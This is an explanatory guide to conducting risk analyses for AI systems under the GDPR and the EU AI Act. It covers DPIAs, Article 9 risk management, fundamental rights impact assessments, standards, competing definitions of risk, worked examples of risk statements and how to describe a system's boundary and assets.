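# How to run a risk analysis for an AI system when the law sets no method

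## What the GDPR and the AI Act require, and what they leave open

A risk analysis of an AI system is a structured judgement about how the system could harm people, how likely and how severe that harm would be, and what the organisation behind the system will do about it. In the European Union, two laws require many organisations to carry one out. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Regulation (EU) 2016/679, governs the processing of personal data, whether or not AI is involved. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, governs AI systems, including those that process no personal data. A bank that scores loan applicants with a machine-learning model falls under both laws.

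Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act sets a method for risk analysis. Both treat risk as a matter of likelihood and severity and attach consequences to the result, but they leave the organisation to choose the scales, arithmetic and cut-off points.

### Risk as a reason and risk as a measure

Lawyers call both laws "risk-based", but the term has two meanings that an assessor has to distinguish. In the first, risk is the reason for a rule. The legislature concludes that a whole class of activities endangers people and places a duty on everyone engaged in it. For example, the AI Act lists software that filters job applications as a high-risk use, and that classification still applies if a company shows that its own software has never hurt anybody.

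In the other, risk determines how much a duty requires. Everyone who holds personal data must secure it, but a clinic with HIV test results owes stronger security than a florist with a mailing list. Here the analysis of the individual case sets the level of effort the law requires.

The GDPR tends to treat risk as a measure and the AI Act tends to treat it as a reason, though each does some of both. "High-risk AI system" is therefore a legal class, and a system may belong to it even if the provider's own analysis scores the risk as low. A system outside the class may still receive a high risk score.

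### The GDPR duties that turn on risk

Most of the GDPR's duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how personal data are processed. Under the general rule in Article 24, the controller must take appropriate technical and organisational measures, in view of the risks to people's rights and freedoms, to comply with the regulation and be able to prove it. Article 25 applies the same approach to design, requiring the controller to build the data protection principles into the system both when choosing the means of processing and during the processing itself. Article 32 requires controllers and processors, the firms that handle data on a controller's behalf, to ensure a level of security appropriate to the risk. Articles 25 and 32 let the organisation consider the state of the art and the cost of a measure, two factors that are not in Article 24.

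None of these three articles requires a separate document called a risk assessment, although it is hard to see how a controller could match measures to risks without making one. Article 35 does require a document. Where processing is likely to result in a high risk to people, the controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it starts. Three cases always count:

- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people, profiling included, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them;
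- large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as health data, or of data about criminal convictions;
- large-scale systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area.

National supervisory authorities add their own lists. Automated credit scoring normally falls under the first case, and a hospital's diagnostic model under the second.

Article 35(7) requires a DPIA to contain at least four things: a systematic description of the processing and its purposes, an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, an assessment of the risks to the people concerned, and the measures the controller plans to take against those risks. The third item is the risk analysis itself, and the article devotes one line to it. The controller must also take advice from its data protection officer if it has one, seek the views of the people affected "where appropriate", and review the processing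 at least when its risk changes.

Under Article 36 of the GDPR, the controller must consult the supervisory authority before starting the processing if the DPIA indicates a high risk. The wording leaves room for dispute about whether this means the risk before or after mitigation. In the consolidated text hosted by the Polish data protection authority, UODO (2016), Article 36(1) refers to processing that would be high-risk "in the absence of measures taken by the controller", which could require consultation after nearly every DPIA. Recitals 84 and 94, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, narrow this to risks that the controller cannot mitigate with available technology at reasonable cost. Once consulted, the authority has eight weeks to give written advice, and may take six more for complex cases. The controller chooses the method for the DPIA, but the authority can still object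 if, for example, the controller has insufficiently identified or mitigated the risk.

### The AI Act: which systems are high-risk

The AI Act divides its duties between the provider, who develops a system and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, who uses a system under its own authority. Its duties on risk analysis apply to high-risk AI systems. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the Act in July 2026. It changed the dates of application and parts of the rules on classification and deployers, but left the article on risk management unchanged.

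The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two routes into the high-risk class. The product route covers AI that is a product under the EU safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if that product needs a conformity assessment by a third party. Medical devices and lifts are typical of these products. The amendment narrowed this route. AI that serves only convenience, performance optimisation or similar ends does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The amendment also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where the Act's risk management rules do not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the machinery regulation.

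The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, among them biometrics, education, employment, essential services such as credit, and law enforcement. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system from that status if it poses no significant risk of harm. The article ties this test to four situations: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. Software that sorts incoming documents into folders plausibly performs a narrow procedural task. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, so most credit-scoring and recruitment tools do not qualify.

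A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market, register the system, and give the document to national authorities on request. This is a small risk assessment, and the Act sets no method for it either. The Commission had to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, but it was still consulting on a draft of its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* until 23 July.

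### The provider's risk management system

Article 9 is the centre of the AI Act's regime for providers. In the consolidated wording, the European Commission's *Article 9*, it has ten paragraphs:

1. The provider must establish, implement, document and maintain a risk management system.
2. The system runs as a repeated process over the whole life of the AI system, in four steps. The provider identifies and analyses known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights in intended use; estimates and evaluates the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse; evaluates further risks that show up in monitoring after sale; and adopts targeted measures.
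3. Only risks that design, development or adequate technical information can reasonably reduce or eliminate fall under the article.
4. The provider must consider how the measures interact with the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and human oversight.
5. The risk that remains, for each hazard and overall, must be acceptable. Design changes come before protective measures, and information and training for deployers complete the set.
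6. The provider must test the system, both to find the right measures and to check that it performs consistently.
7. Tests may take place in real-world conditions.
8. Testing must happen before the system goes on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has defined beforehand.
9. The provider must consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.
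10. Providers with risk management duties under other EU laws may combine the procedures.

The third paragraph matters because it limits the provider's analysis to risks that design choices can reduce. The provider of an exam-grading system must therefore include the risk of biased grades, which better training data can reduce. It may leave out the question of whether a school should grade by machine at all, because no design choice can resolve it. If anyone has to examine that question, it is the deployer.

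### The deployer's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk system from Annex III. The duty covers public bodies and private entities that provide public services, except where the system manages critical infrastructure. Recital 96 includes education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice among these services. The duty also covers any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. A private employer that provides no public services does not have to carry out a FRIA for a recruitment tool, even though the tool is high-risk.

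The European Commission's *Article 27* lists six items for the deployer's assessment. The deployer describes the process in which it will use the system, and the period and frequency of use. It identifies the categories of people likely to be affected and, using information from the provider, the specific risks of harm to them. It also describes how human oversight will work and what it will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and ways to complain. It then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results, using a template that the AI Office, part of the Commission, has to develop. Since the July amendment, the deployer may refer to its DPIA or copy parts of it where the two documents overlap.

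The AI Act's list requires more context than Article 35(7) of the GDPR but less evaluation. It omits the DPIA's test of necessity and proportionality. It also does not mention likelihood or severity, which enter only through the Act's general definition of risk.

### When the duties apply

The GDPR has applied since May 2018, so a controller that runs an AI system on personal data may already have to carry out a DPIA. The AI Act's duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The FRIA duty covers only Annex III uses, so it applies from 2 December 2027.

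If a provider lawfully placed one unit of a given type and model on the market before the relevant date, the new duties do not apply to further units unless the design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030. If a bank buys an established scoring model in 2027, the provider may therefore have no duty to produce an Article 9 file for it, but the bank's own duty to carry out a DPIA still applies in full.

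### What is missing from the texts

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act contains a scale that an assessor could use to score a risk. The GDPR distinguishes "risk" from "high risk" but defines neither risk nor the boundary between the two. It also sets no number for "large scale"; its recitals only exclude an individual doctor's or lawyer's processing of data about their patients or clients. The AI Act refers to probability and severity but does not specify how many levels each should have, what the levels mean, or the period and number of people for which to estimate probability.

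The AI Act doesn't give a formula for calculating risk either. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the whole Act, reproduces the definition in Article 3(2), which says that risk is the "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity. An assessor could therefore multiply the two ratings or look them up in a coloured table, and these methods can rank the same harms differently. Suppose both quantities are rated from 1 to 4. A very severe but very unlikely harm (severity 4, probability 1) and a moderate, fairly unlikely one (2 and 2) both score 4 when multiplied. A table that never lets the highest severity count as low risk would rank the first above the second.

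Neither law gives a complete list of threats. Article 32 of the GDPR lists destruction, loss, alteration, and unauthorised disclosure of or access to data. Article 15 of the AI Act lists several attacks on AI systems, including data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. Neither law lists the harms that arise when a system works as designed, such as a correct but demeaning inference about someone's health.

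Article 7(2) of the AI Act comes closest to a guide on severity. It lists factors such as the intensity of the harm, how many people it can reach, whether they can opt out, how much power the deployer has over them, and whether anyone can reverse the outcome. These are criteria for the Commission when it considers adding uses to Annex III. The Act gives them no weights and doesn't require providers or deployers to apply them, but an assessor may borrow them.

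Last, Article 9(5) of the AI Act requires the remaining risk to be judged acceptable but gives no threshold or other criterion for that judgement. Article 9(8) requires the provider to define its testing thresholds in advance, so it is odd that nothing in Article 9 requires it to decide in advance what level of risk it will accept.

Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, split the AI Act's chapter on high-risk requirements into 111 candidate requirements, using the text's numbering and the verbs "shall", "must" and "may" as markers. They removed the four from Article 8, which only points to the articles after it, then seven permissions, six statements addressed to bodies such as the Commission, and seven that only introduce others. That left 87 requirements in Articles 9 to 15. Four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research sorted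 each one into one of three groups: requirements that directly address a source of risk specific to AI, requirements to run a process, and requirements to produce documentation. A vote weighted by each rater's stated confidence decided the final label.

| Article | Requirements | AI-specific risk source | Process | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 Risk management | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 10 Data and data governance | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
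| 11 Technical documentation | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 Record-keeping | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 13 Transparency to deployers | 16 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 14 Human oversight | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 15 Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 87 | 27 | 40 | 20 |

Only 27 of the 87 requirements (31%) directly concern an AI-specific risk source. All 18 requirements in Article 9 are about process, so the article that obliges providers to find risks names no AI-specific source to look for. Schnitzer and colleagues had to derive their list of 40 sources from the surrounding articles. They interpret this as a deliberate decision to leave the task to providers, and they call their list a minimum because Article 9 covers every reasonably foreseeable risk.

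The exact split may be unreliable, because all four raters work at the same institution and none was chosen for legal expertise. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored 0.69 overall but 0.61 for the risk category, where one pair scored only 0.46. A lawyer might well classify a few requirements differently. The study also uses the text of the Act from before the July 2026 amendment, which moved a paragraph on sensitive data out of Article 10. The finding on Article 9 is more reliable, because the article's wording has not changed and anyone can check the finding by reading its ten paragraphs.

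### Why legislators left the method open

The GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive, required controllers to notify the authorities of their processing in general, regardless of the risk. According to recital 89 of the GDPR, in the copy published by UODO, this created administrative and financial burdens without always improving data protection. The legislature replaced it with procedures that focus on processing likely to be high-risk, which meant relying on controllers to judge the risk of their own processing. Recital 98 suggests that industry bodies could use codes of conduct to calibrate the duties to the risk, so the drafters expected somebody to supply more detail.

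The AI Act leaves the method open because it follows a long-standing division of labour in EU product law. The legislature writes essential requirements, and standardisation bodies turn them into technical specifications, which they can revise far more easily than Parliament and Council can revise a regulation. There is a good case for this where the question is technical. A formula that suits a lift controller would be of little use for an exam-grading system, and a list of attacks from 2024 would already have gaps.

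The case for leaving the acceptance threshold open is weaker. How much risk of wrongful refusal a benefits claimant should bear is a question of values, and engineers on a committee have no special standing to answer it. Leaving the method open also makes risk analyses harder to compare, since two banks with the same model can follow the law equally carefully and rank the same risk differently.

Member States may have some room to narrow the gap for deployers. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that the FRIA is a minimum, so national authorities may demand stricter scrutiny before a system goes into use, but that the Act fully harmonises providers' duties. If that is right, a national authority could require more of its own public bodies than Article 27 does, but no Member State could write its own version of Article 9.

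### What fills the gap

Providers are meant to find the missing method mainly in harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission requests and whose references appear in the Official Journal. Using them is voluntary, but if a provider does, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standardisation organisations, are responsible for the AI Act standards. Their programme follows the structure of the Act, with one standard planned for risk management (Article 9) and others for dataset quality and the handling of bias (Article 10), logging, transparency and human oversight (Articles 12 to 14), accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15), and the provider's quality management system (Article 17).

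By October 2026 only the quality management standard had been published. It covers the responsibilities, procedures and records through which a provider organises compliance. The risk management standard, draft prEN 18228, would matter most for the questions here but was still unfinished. Recital 40 of the amending regulation gives the late standards, late guidance and slow appointment of national authorities as reasons for the new dates. The amendment also requires the Commission to request standards that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and the product safety laws together, and to publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on combining the risk management procedures. The programme includes no standard for the deployer's FRIA.

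EU legislation may lead to a common method for risk analysis under the GDPR. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a second, broader "Digital Omnibus" (procedure 2025/0360), separate from the one on AI. It would have the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, prepare a common template and methodology for DPIAs, along with EU-wide lists of processing that does and does not need a DPIA. The Commission could then adopt them in an implementing act. The proposal binds nobody unless Parliament and Council adopt it, and they may change it first. The Board already has its own template for what to record, but a methodology would also have to set out how to reach the result. An organisation that chooses a method now would do well to record its raw estimates of likelihood and severity next to the final level, so that it can convert them later.

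Until then most assessors fall back on voluntary frameworks. ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization, gives guidelines for managing any kind of risk in any kind of organisation. ISO/IEC 23894, from 2023, applies them to AI and adds material on AI-related risk sources and on the stages of a system's life. Neither gives a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. They share a sequence of steps:

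1. Establish the scope, the context and the criteria. The assessor decides what the analysis covers and which levels of risk the organisation will accept.
2. Identify the risks: what could happen, from what source, and to whom.
3. Analyse them, which includes estimating likelihood and consequences.
4. Evaluate them, by comparing the results with the criteria from the first step.
5. Treat the risks that fail the comparison, then check what remains.

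Consultation, monitoring and record-keeping accompany all five steps. The order matters most at the beginning, because an organisation that sets its criteria before it sees the scores cannot quietly adjust them to let a favourite project through. Article 9 of the AI Act includes the same basic steps of identification, evaluation, treatment and monitoring, but not the early criteria. Article 35(7) of the GDPR condenses these steps into two of its four items.

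Neither framework supplies the missing numbers. An organisation that follows ISO 31000 still chooses its own scales, its own way of combining them and its own threshold. It also has to change whose harm it assesses. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which an organisation will naturally read as its own objectives. On that reading, a leak of patient records that never becomes public might count as minor. Under the GDPR and the AI Act, the leak's seriousness depends on the harm to the patients, whether or not the organisation suffers too.

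## What counts as a risk, and to whom

In AI risk analysis, a risk is a scenario in which an event harms people, judged by how likely it is and how severe the harm would be. "The recruitment tool might be biased" does not yet describe a risk, because it specifies neither an event nor who would be harmed. Official definitions differ on whose losses count and on whether a risk must involve someone breaking the law. An assessor who adopts one without noticing these differences can leave out whole categories of harm.

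### The official definitions

Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). The definition mentions neither a victim nor a breach of law, and the Act never defines harm. The European Commission's slides *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024) take a definition from product safety law, where harm means injury or damage. Other articles of the Act refer to harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) adds democracy, the rule of law and the environment, which the Act also aims to protect.

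The GDPR doesn't define risk, as Kloza, D’hulst and Aouadi (2025) point out in *What could possibly go wrong?*, but two of its recitals describe it. Recital 75, reproduced in the Weizenbaum Institute's *The Concept of “Risk” in the GDPR*, refers to risks to the rights and freedoms of natural persons from processing that could lead to physical, material or non-material damage. Its examples include discrimination, identity theft, financial loss and loss of control over one's own data. The last item in the recital, as given in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, is processing that involves a large amount of data and affects a large number of people, which is a circumstance that can make harm worse rather than a harm itself. Under recital 76 (gdpr-info.eu, *Recital 76 Risk Assessment*), the assessor should evaluate risk objectively, considering the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing.

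ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. ERA's *Risk*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, explains in its notes that an effect is any deviation from what was expected and can be positive, so an unexpected rise in sales is as much a risk as a fall. The AI Act's definition counts only harm, so a system's benefits do not reduce its risk. An assessor weighs the benefits separately, for example when examining in a DPIA whether the processing is proportionate.

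The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) treats a risk as a scenario that describes an event and its consequences. This wording appears in the explainer to the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), which the Board adopted for public consultation in March 2026. It goes back to the *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017) by the Board's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party. The EDPB calls the combination of likelihood and severity the "risk level", whereas the AI Act calls it the "risk". An assessor can use both definitions by describing the scenario first and then grading it by likelihood and severity. With the Act's definition alone, an assessor could write "medium risk" and never record what might happen.

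The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions, under a regulation that closely resembles the GDPR. The EDPS's *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) describes a risk in four parts:

- The source is the processing of personal data when an institution buys, develops or uses an AI system.
- The event is a situation in which that processing would interfere with people's fundamental rights.
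- The consequence is the material or non-material harm this might cause them.
- The control is whatever the institution can do to make the event less likely or less harmful.

ISO 31000 usually expresses risk in terms of sources, events, consequences and likelihood. The EDPS replaces likelihood with control, which is a little awkward because a risk exists whether or not anyone has a control for it, and an assessor needs to see the risk both before and after a new measure. More importantly, the EDPS narrows the event, for the rest of the guidance, to non-compliance with an explicit provision of data protection law.

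### Whose risk, and which "high risk"

Risks to the organisation, such as fines, lawsuits and bad press, can be very different from the risks to people. If a landlord's screening tool rejects reliable tenants, the landlord loses nothing as long as other applicants are waiting, but the rejected families may have nowhere to live.

The Article 29 Working Party notes that a DPIA considers risks to the people whose data the controller processes, whereas information security usually considers risks to the organisation. It also warns that controllers cannot escape their responsibility by buying insurance. The EDPS's summary of ISO 31000 does list "transfer" among the ways to deal with a risk, but transfer can protect the organisation's money while doing very little for a patient's privacy. If a hospital leaks patients' diagnoses, an insurance policy can reimburse the hospital for the cost, but the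 diagnoses are still public.

JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's research service, finds "fundamental differences" between managing risks to an organisation's objectives and addressing risks to individuals. The European standard now in preparation follows the second approach. The draft in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* applies to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), from the European trade union confederation, adds that these risks may affect individuals, organisations, markets and society. "Organisations" here probably means those harmed by a system, such as a small firm that loses a contract because of a faulty score, rather than a provider facing fines. An organisation can also analyse its own exposure, but it should use a separate register so that a large potential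 fine never lowers the priority of a serious harm.

In the AI Act, "high-risk" is a legal class, not a score. This is easy to forget when reading *Risk levels*, a page by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, because it gives the Article 3(2) definition of risk and then describes the Act's levels of risk as if someone had calculated each system's level. The Bundesnetzagentur gives email spam filters as an example of AI with few or no obligations, but a spam filter could still score high in a risk analysis if an asylum authority used it and it discarded appeals. The legal class and the score therefore belong in separate fields of the analysis.

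### Four hard cases

The definitions give different answers in the following cases.

| Case | AI Act | GDPR recitals | ISO 31000 | EDPS | EDPB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lawful system works as intended and harms people | Covered | Covered | Only if their welfare is an objective | Missed | Covered |
| A breach harms nobody | Not a risk | Not a risk | A risk if it threatens an objective | An event without a consequence | Not a risk |
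| Harm spreads thinly over a group | Depends on how the assessor defines the event | Covered; large numbers count | Only if the group's welfare is an objective | Only if there is a breach | Covered; large numbers aggravate |
| Harm reaches people whose data nobody processed | Covered | Recital 75 covers it, recital 76 does not | Only if their welfare is an objective | Missed | Missed |

As an example of a lawful system, suppose a supermarket chain uses software that matches staff hours to the expected number of customers. The software is accurate, uses no more data than it needs and respects labour law. Staff still learn their hours late, and some lose income or can't arrange childcare. Since nobody has broken a rule, nothing here counts as an event under the EDPS definition. The EDPB has a separate step for risks that exist "even if everything works exactly as designed". One could argue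 that the schedule does count as an event under the EDPS definition because it violates the broad principle of fairness, but the assessor would have to find the harm first to establish the breach, and the breach would add nothing to the analysis.

Conversely, a breach can occur without harm, such as a missing entry in the record of processing activities that Article 30 of the GDPR requires. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Bundesrepublik Deutschland (Boîte electronique judiciaire)* (2023) concerned an asylum seeker's electronic file, which the German migration office had passed to a court. The Court held that failures to keep a record and to agree on joint responsibility did not make the processing unlawful, as the law firm HÄRTING explains in its commentary *Good things come in threes*. These failures alone therefore gave the asylum seeker no right to have the data erased.

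On the same day, the Court ruled in a case about the Austrian postal service that a mere infringement of the GDPR gives no right to compensation (Agence Europe, *CJEU rules infringement of GDPR does not, by itself, confer right*). The person must have suffered damage, which the Bavarian Data Protection Commissioner (2023) summarises as verifiable but not necessarily serious. Both judgments are about remedies, not risk analysis, but they would make little sense if breach and harm were the same thing.

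The controller must still fix the gap in its record, and an authority can fine the controller for it. The gap is a risk source only if it could lead to harm. Otherwise, it belongs on a list of legal defects. For example, if the missing entry means that nobody remembers that a supplier has a copy of the data, that copy may survive a request for erasure and leak later.

Harm spread thinly across many people is harder to assess, because the result depends on what the assessor counts as one event. Suppose a job site shows well-paid vacancies to women slightly less often than to equally qualified men, and each omission has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making a woman miss out on a job. If the event is a single omission, the likelihood of harm is 0.001%, which most scales would treat as negligible. But if the event is a year of the site's operation, with 10 million such omissions, the expected number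 of lost jobs is 10,000,000 × 0.00001 = 100.

Gasiola and colleagues describe the same effect with social media posts that each harm mental health a little, and recommend estimating probability under more than one interpretation. The assessor should estimate how many people the harm would reach, as well as the probability that at least one person will suffer harm during the year. That probability would be close to 100% whether women were expected to lose 10 jobs or 10,000 because of the site.

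The AI Act does not settle whether a minor harm to many people counts as a risk. In the European Parliament's negotiating text, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, "significant risk" depended partly on whether a risk could affect many people or a particular group. The final Article 3 does not define the term, and it mentions the "collective interests of individuals" only when defining a widespread infringement. The EDPB treats a very large number of affected people as an aggravating factor, but this matters only if the assessor has not already dismissed the harm as trivial.

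Suppose a bank's scoring model wrongly refuses a self-employed builder a loan, and he has to lay off two workers about whom the bank holds no data. The AI Act's definition of risk covers their loss because it doesn't restrict who the victim may be. The GDPR is inconsistent. Recital 75 refers to "natural persons", but recital 76 refers to "the data subject", the person whose data the controller processes. Article 35(7) requires the controller to assess risks to data subjects, but also to plan measures that take account of "data subjects and other persons concerned". The safer reading includes the two workers, because a controller can hardly take account of their interests without first considering what might happen to them.

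### Compliance as a stand-in for harm

The EDPS treats non-compliance as the event because data protection law exists to protect people's rights, and its provisions are the legislature's own list of what that protection requires. Compliance can therefore serve as "a proxy" for protecting those rights. It is also much easier to check. A developer can test whether a system deletes data on request, but may not know how to assess an interference with human dignity, and whether anyone can measure such an interference is disputed. Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, concede that fundamental rights are often indeterminate and that companies, especially small ones, may be unprepared to apply them directly.

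The proxy also has some support in the law and its history. Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, an incident involving health is "serious" only if it leads to death or serious harm, but one involving fundamental rights is serious if someone infringes an obligation meant to protect those rights. *Risk to the Right to the Protection of Personal Data* (Böröcz, 2016) says the legislature intended the DPIA to facilitate compliant processing.

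Critics object that the proxy turns risk analysis into a checklist. The assessor ticks off each article and reports a low risk without considering the supermarket's staff. Ferrigno and colleagues distinguish an AI system's effect on compliance from its detriment to fundamental rights, and argue that an assessment needs both. An assessment that looks only for violated obligations covers rights "indirectly". They propose assessing the detriment directly, by examining concrete scenarios of use and weighing the rights each scenario promotes against those it damages.

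Defining risk as non-compliance is also circular, because the GDPR requires measures appropriate to the risk. A controller therefore has to assess the risk before it can know whether it complies. Kloza and colleagues list the relationship between compliance risk and risk to rights among the open problems of data protection law. They propose a broader concept, "negative consequences", because data processing can go wrong in ways that risk to rights doesn't cover.

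A defender of the proxy can reply that the EDPS itself limits its guidance. The guidance covers only a few principles for which technical measures exist, such as accuracy and security. The EDPS states that its list is not exhaustive and that nobody should rely on the document as compliance guidelines. Each institution must still analyse its own system and estimate likelihood and impact.

This reply justifies using the guidance as a source of ideas, but it doesn't justify defining risk as non-compliance. An assessor can use each legal provision as a prompt and ask who would suffer, and how, if the system violated it. The assessor then has to ask who could still suffer, and how, if the system violated nothing. If the assessor finds an actual breach, the organisation has to correct it, however low the risk score.

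### How to write a risk statement

Kloza and colleagues still find imprecisely described risks and confused concepts in DPIAs, and common templates make both mistakes easy. GÉANT's *Risk Assessment*, a table from the European research network organisation, has columns for risks, impacts, sources and threats, but its sample entry under "risks" is "Illegitimate access to personal data", an event that could involve a list of office phone numbers or a file of psychiatric reports. Copying the section headings of the EDPS guidance into a risk register would also mix categories, because "Bias in training personal data" is a source and "Incomplete rectification or erasure" is an event.

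A usable risk statement includes the source, the event, the people affected and the harm to them. A simple pattern is "because of this source, this event could happen, and these people would suffer this harm".

A bad example for a recruitment tool would be:

> Risk of algorithmic bias and reputational damage.

A good one would be:

> The tool may rank qualified applicants returning from a career break below the interview cut-off in the 2027 recruitment round, because its training data contain few such people. These applicants, most of them women, would lose the chance of a job and the income from it.

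The bad example combines a possible source with a loss to the employer, and nobody could estimate its likelihood. The good one includes information the assessor can use at each later step. The assessor can use the source to identify a remedy, such as more representative data, and can use the event and the period to estimate likelihood, for instance by running the tool on past applications from returners. The assessor can judge severity from the people affected and the harm.

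Existing controls and scores should go in separate columns, because they may change while the scenario stays the same. If one event could cause two very different harms, such as a lost interview and the exposure of a medical condition, each harm needs its own statement. If a system harms people while working as designed, the event is its normal operation, such as the supermarket's software publishing next week's shifts on a Friday evening.

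## Describing the system, its assets and its existing controls

The first working step is to describe the system, because two assessors who disagree about a score may have different systems in mind or assume different protections. For example, a hospital might buy a general language model, fine-tune it (train it further) on its own past consultation letters, and build it into a tool that drafts new letters for doctors to check. Before anyone can score a risk, the hospital has to decide where this system begins and ends, list the components that could harm people, and record which protections already work.

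### Drawing the boundary

Setting the system's boundary starts with stating its purpose. "Drafting letters after outpatient appointments, for a doctor to check and sign" is specific enough to exclude other uses. "Improving clinical documentation" is too vague, because it would also cover a tool that codes diagnoses for billing, which could harm patients in other ways.

The description next covers the people affected, who often form two groups. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) points out that developers often design a model to draw inferences about people other than those whose data trained it. The hospital's tool writes about current patients but was trained on the letters of former ones. It could expose the former patients' diagnoses, even though they don't benefit from it. The letters also mention relatives, for instance in a family history of cancer.

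The assessor then divides the processing into phases and traces the data from collection through use, storage and sharing to deletion, including every processor and sub-processor, as the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026) recommends. This is a good way to find forgotten copies. The hospital might discover that its hosting company keeps each dictation for 30 days for troubleshooting, which nobody at the hospital had planned for.

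The EDPS divides an AI system's life into nine stages: inception, data acquisition and preparation, development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, continuous validation (for systems that keep learning in use), re-evaluation and retirement. If an organisation buys a system, the supplier handles some of these stages. The EDPS advises buyers to evaluate the risks before they commit any budget. Retirement is easy to overlook, but the hospital should know who will delete the fine-tuned model when it changes supplier.

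Finally, the assessor records what the analysis leaves out and why, for which the EDPB template has a field. An assessor can leave out an activity without leaving out its consequences. The hospital cannot analyse how its supplier originally trained the model, but if that training causes errors in patients' letters, the errors belong in the hospital's analysis. A boundary statement could read:

> This analysis covers drafting outpatient letters (from dictation to deletion of the draft), fine-tuning the model on letters from 2019 to 2025, and hosting by an outside company. It excludes the supplier's original training, which we cannot inspect, though we assess its effects on our letters. It also excludes the patient record system, which has its own DPIA.

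### Models and systems

An AI model is only one component of an AI system, although people often use the two terms as synonyms. The EDPS describes a model as a mathematical representation whose parameters capture the patterns in its training data. A model needs other software before anyone can use it. A system can also contain several models. In the EDPS's example, a voice translator uses one model to turn speech into text, a second to translate the text and a third to turn the translation into speech.

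In the hospital, the model is a large file of numbers. The system includes this file, along with the standing instructions, the search function that fetches facts from the patient record, the doctor's screen and the doctor's check. An assessor who confuses the model with the system can credit a protection to the wrong one. For example, a filter that removes names from drafts protects patients against doctors who use the tool, but not against a thief who copies the model file. If the supplier replaces the model with a new version, earlier test results may no longer hold, even though the doctor's screen looks the same.

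### What counts as an asset

The EDPB defines an asset as any tangible or intangible resource used to process personal data. Its examples include servers, databases, models, staff, buildings and contracts. Almost anything in an office would fit this definition, so the EDPB says the list should include assets "whose compromise would plausibly impact rights and freedoms in a non-trivial way". Assets that store personal data, control access to them or face the public usually qualify. Small, generic or easily replaced items usually do not need their own entry.

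This test needs two adjustments for AI. "Compromise" suggests an attacker, but an asset can also harm people by failing on its own. And under the AI Act, an asset can matter even if it contains no personal data. For example, if the hospital checks its model on 500 invented letters that are too easy, it may trust an unsafe model, so the test set belongs on the list of assets.

Information security usually treats an asset as something of value to the organisation. The French data protection authority, CNIL, adapted a security method from France's cybersecurity agency to protect people instead. CNIL's *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA)* (2015) separates the personal data, which the organisation has to protect, from the "supporting assets" the data rely on. A patient file is personal data, and the laptop that holds it is a supporting asset.

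Listing the data separately from the supporting assets that hold it helps with scoring. In the CNIL's method, severity depends mainly on what could happen to people if someone saw, changed or lost the data. Likelihood depends mainly on the vulnerabilities of the supporting assets and the capabilities of the people or events that threaten them. Moving a patient file to a better-protected laptop therefore makes a leak less likely but no less harmful.

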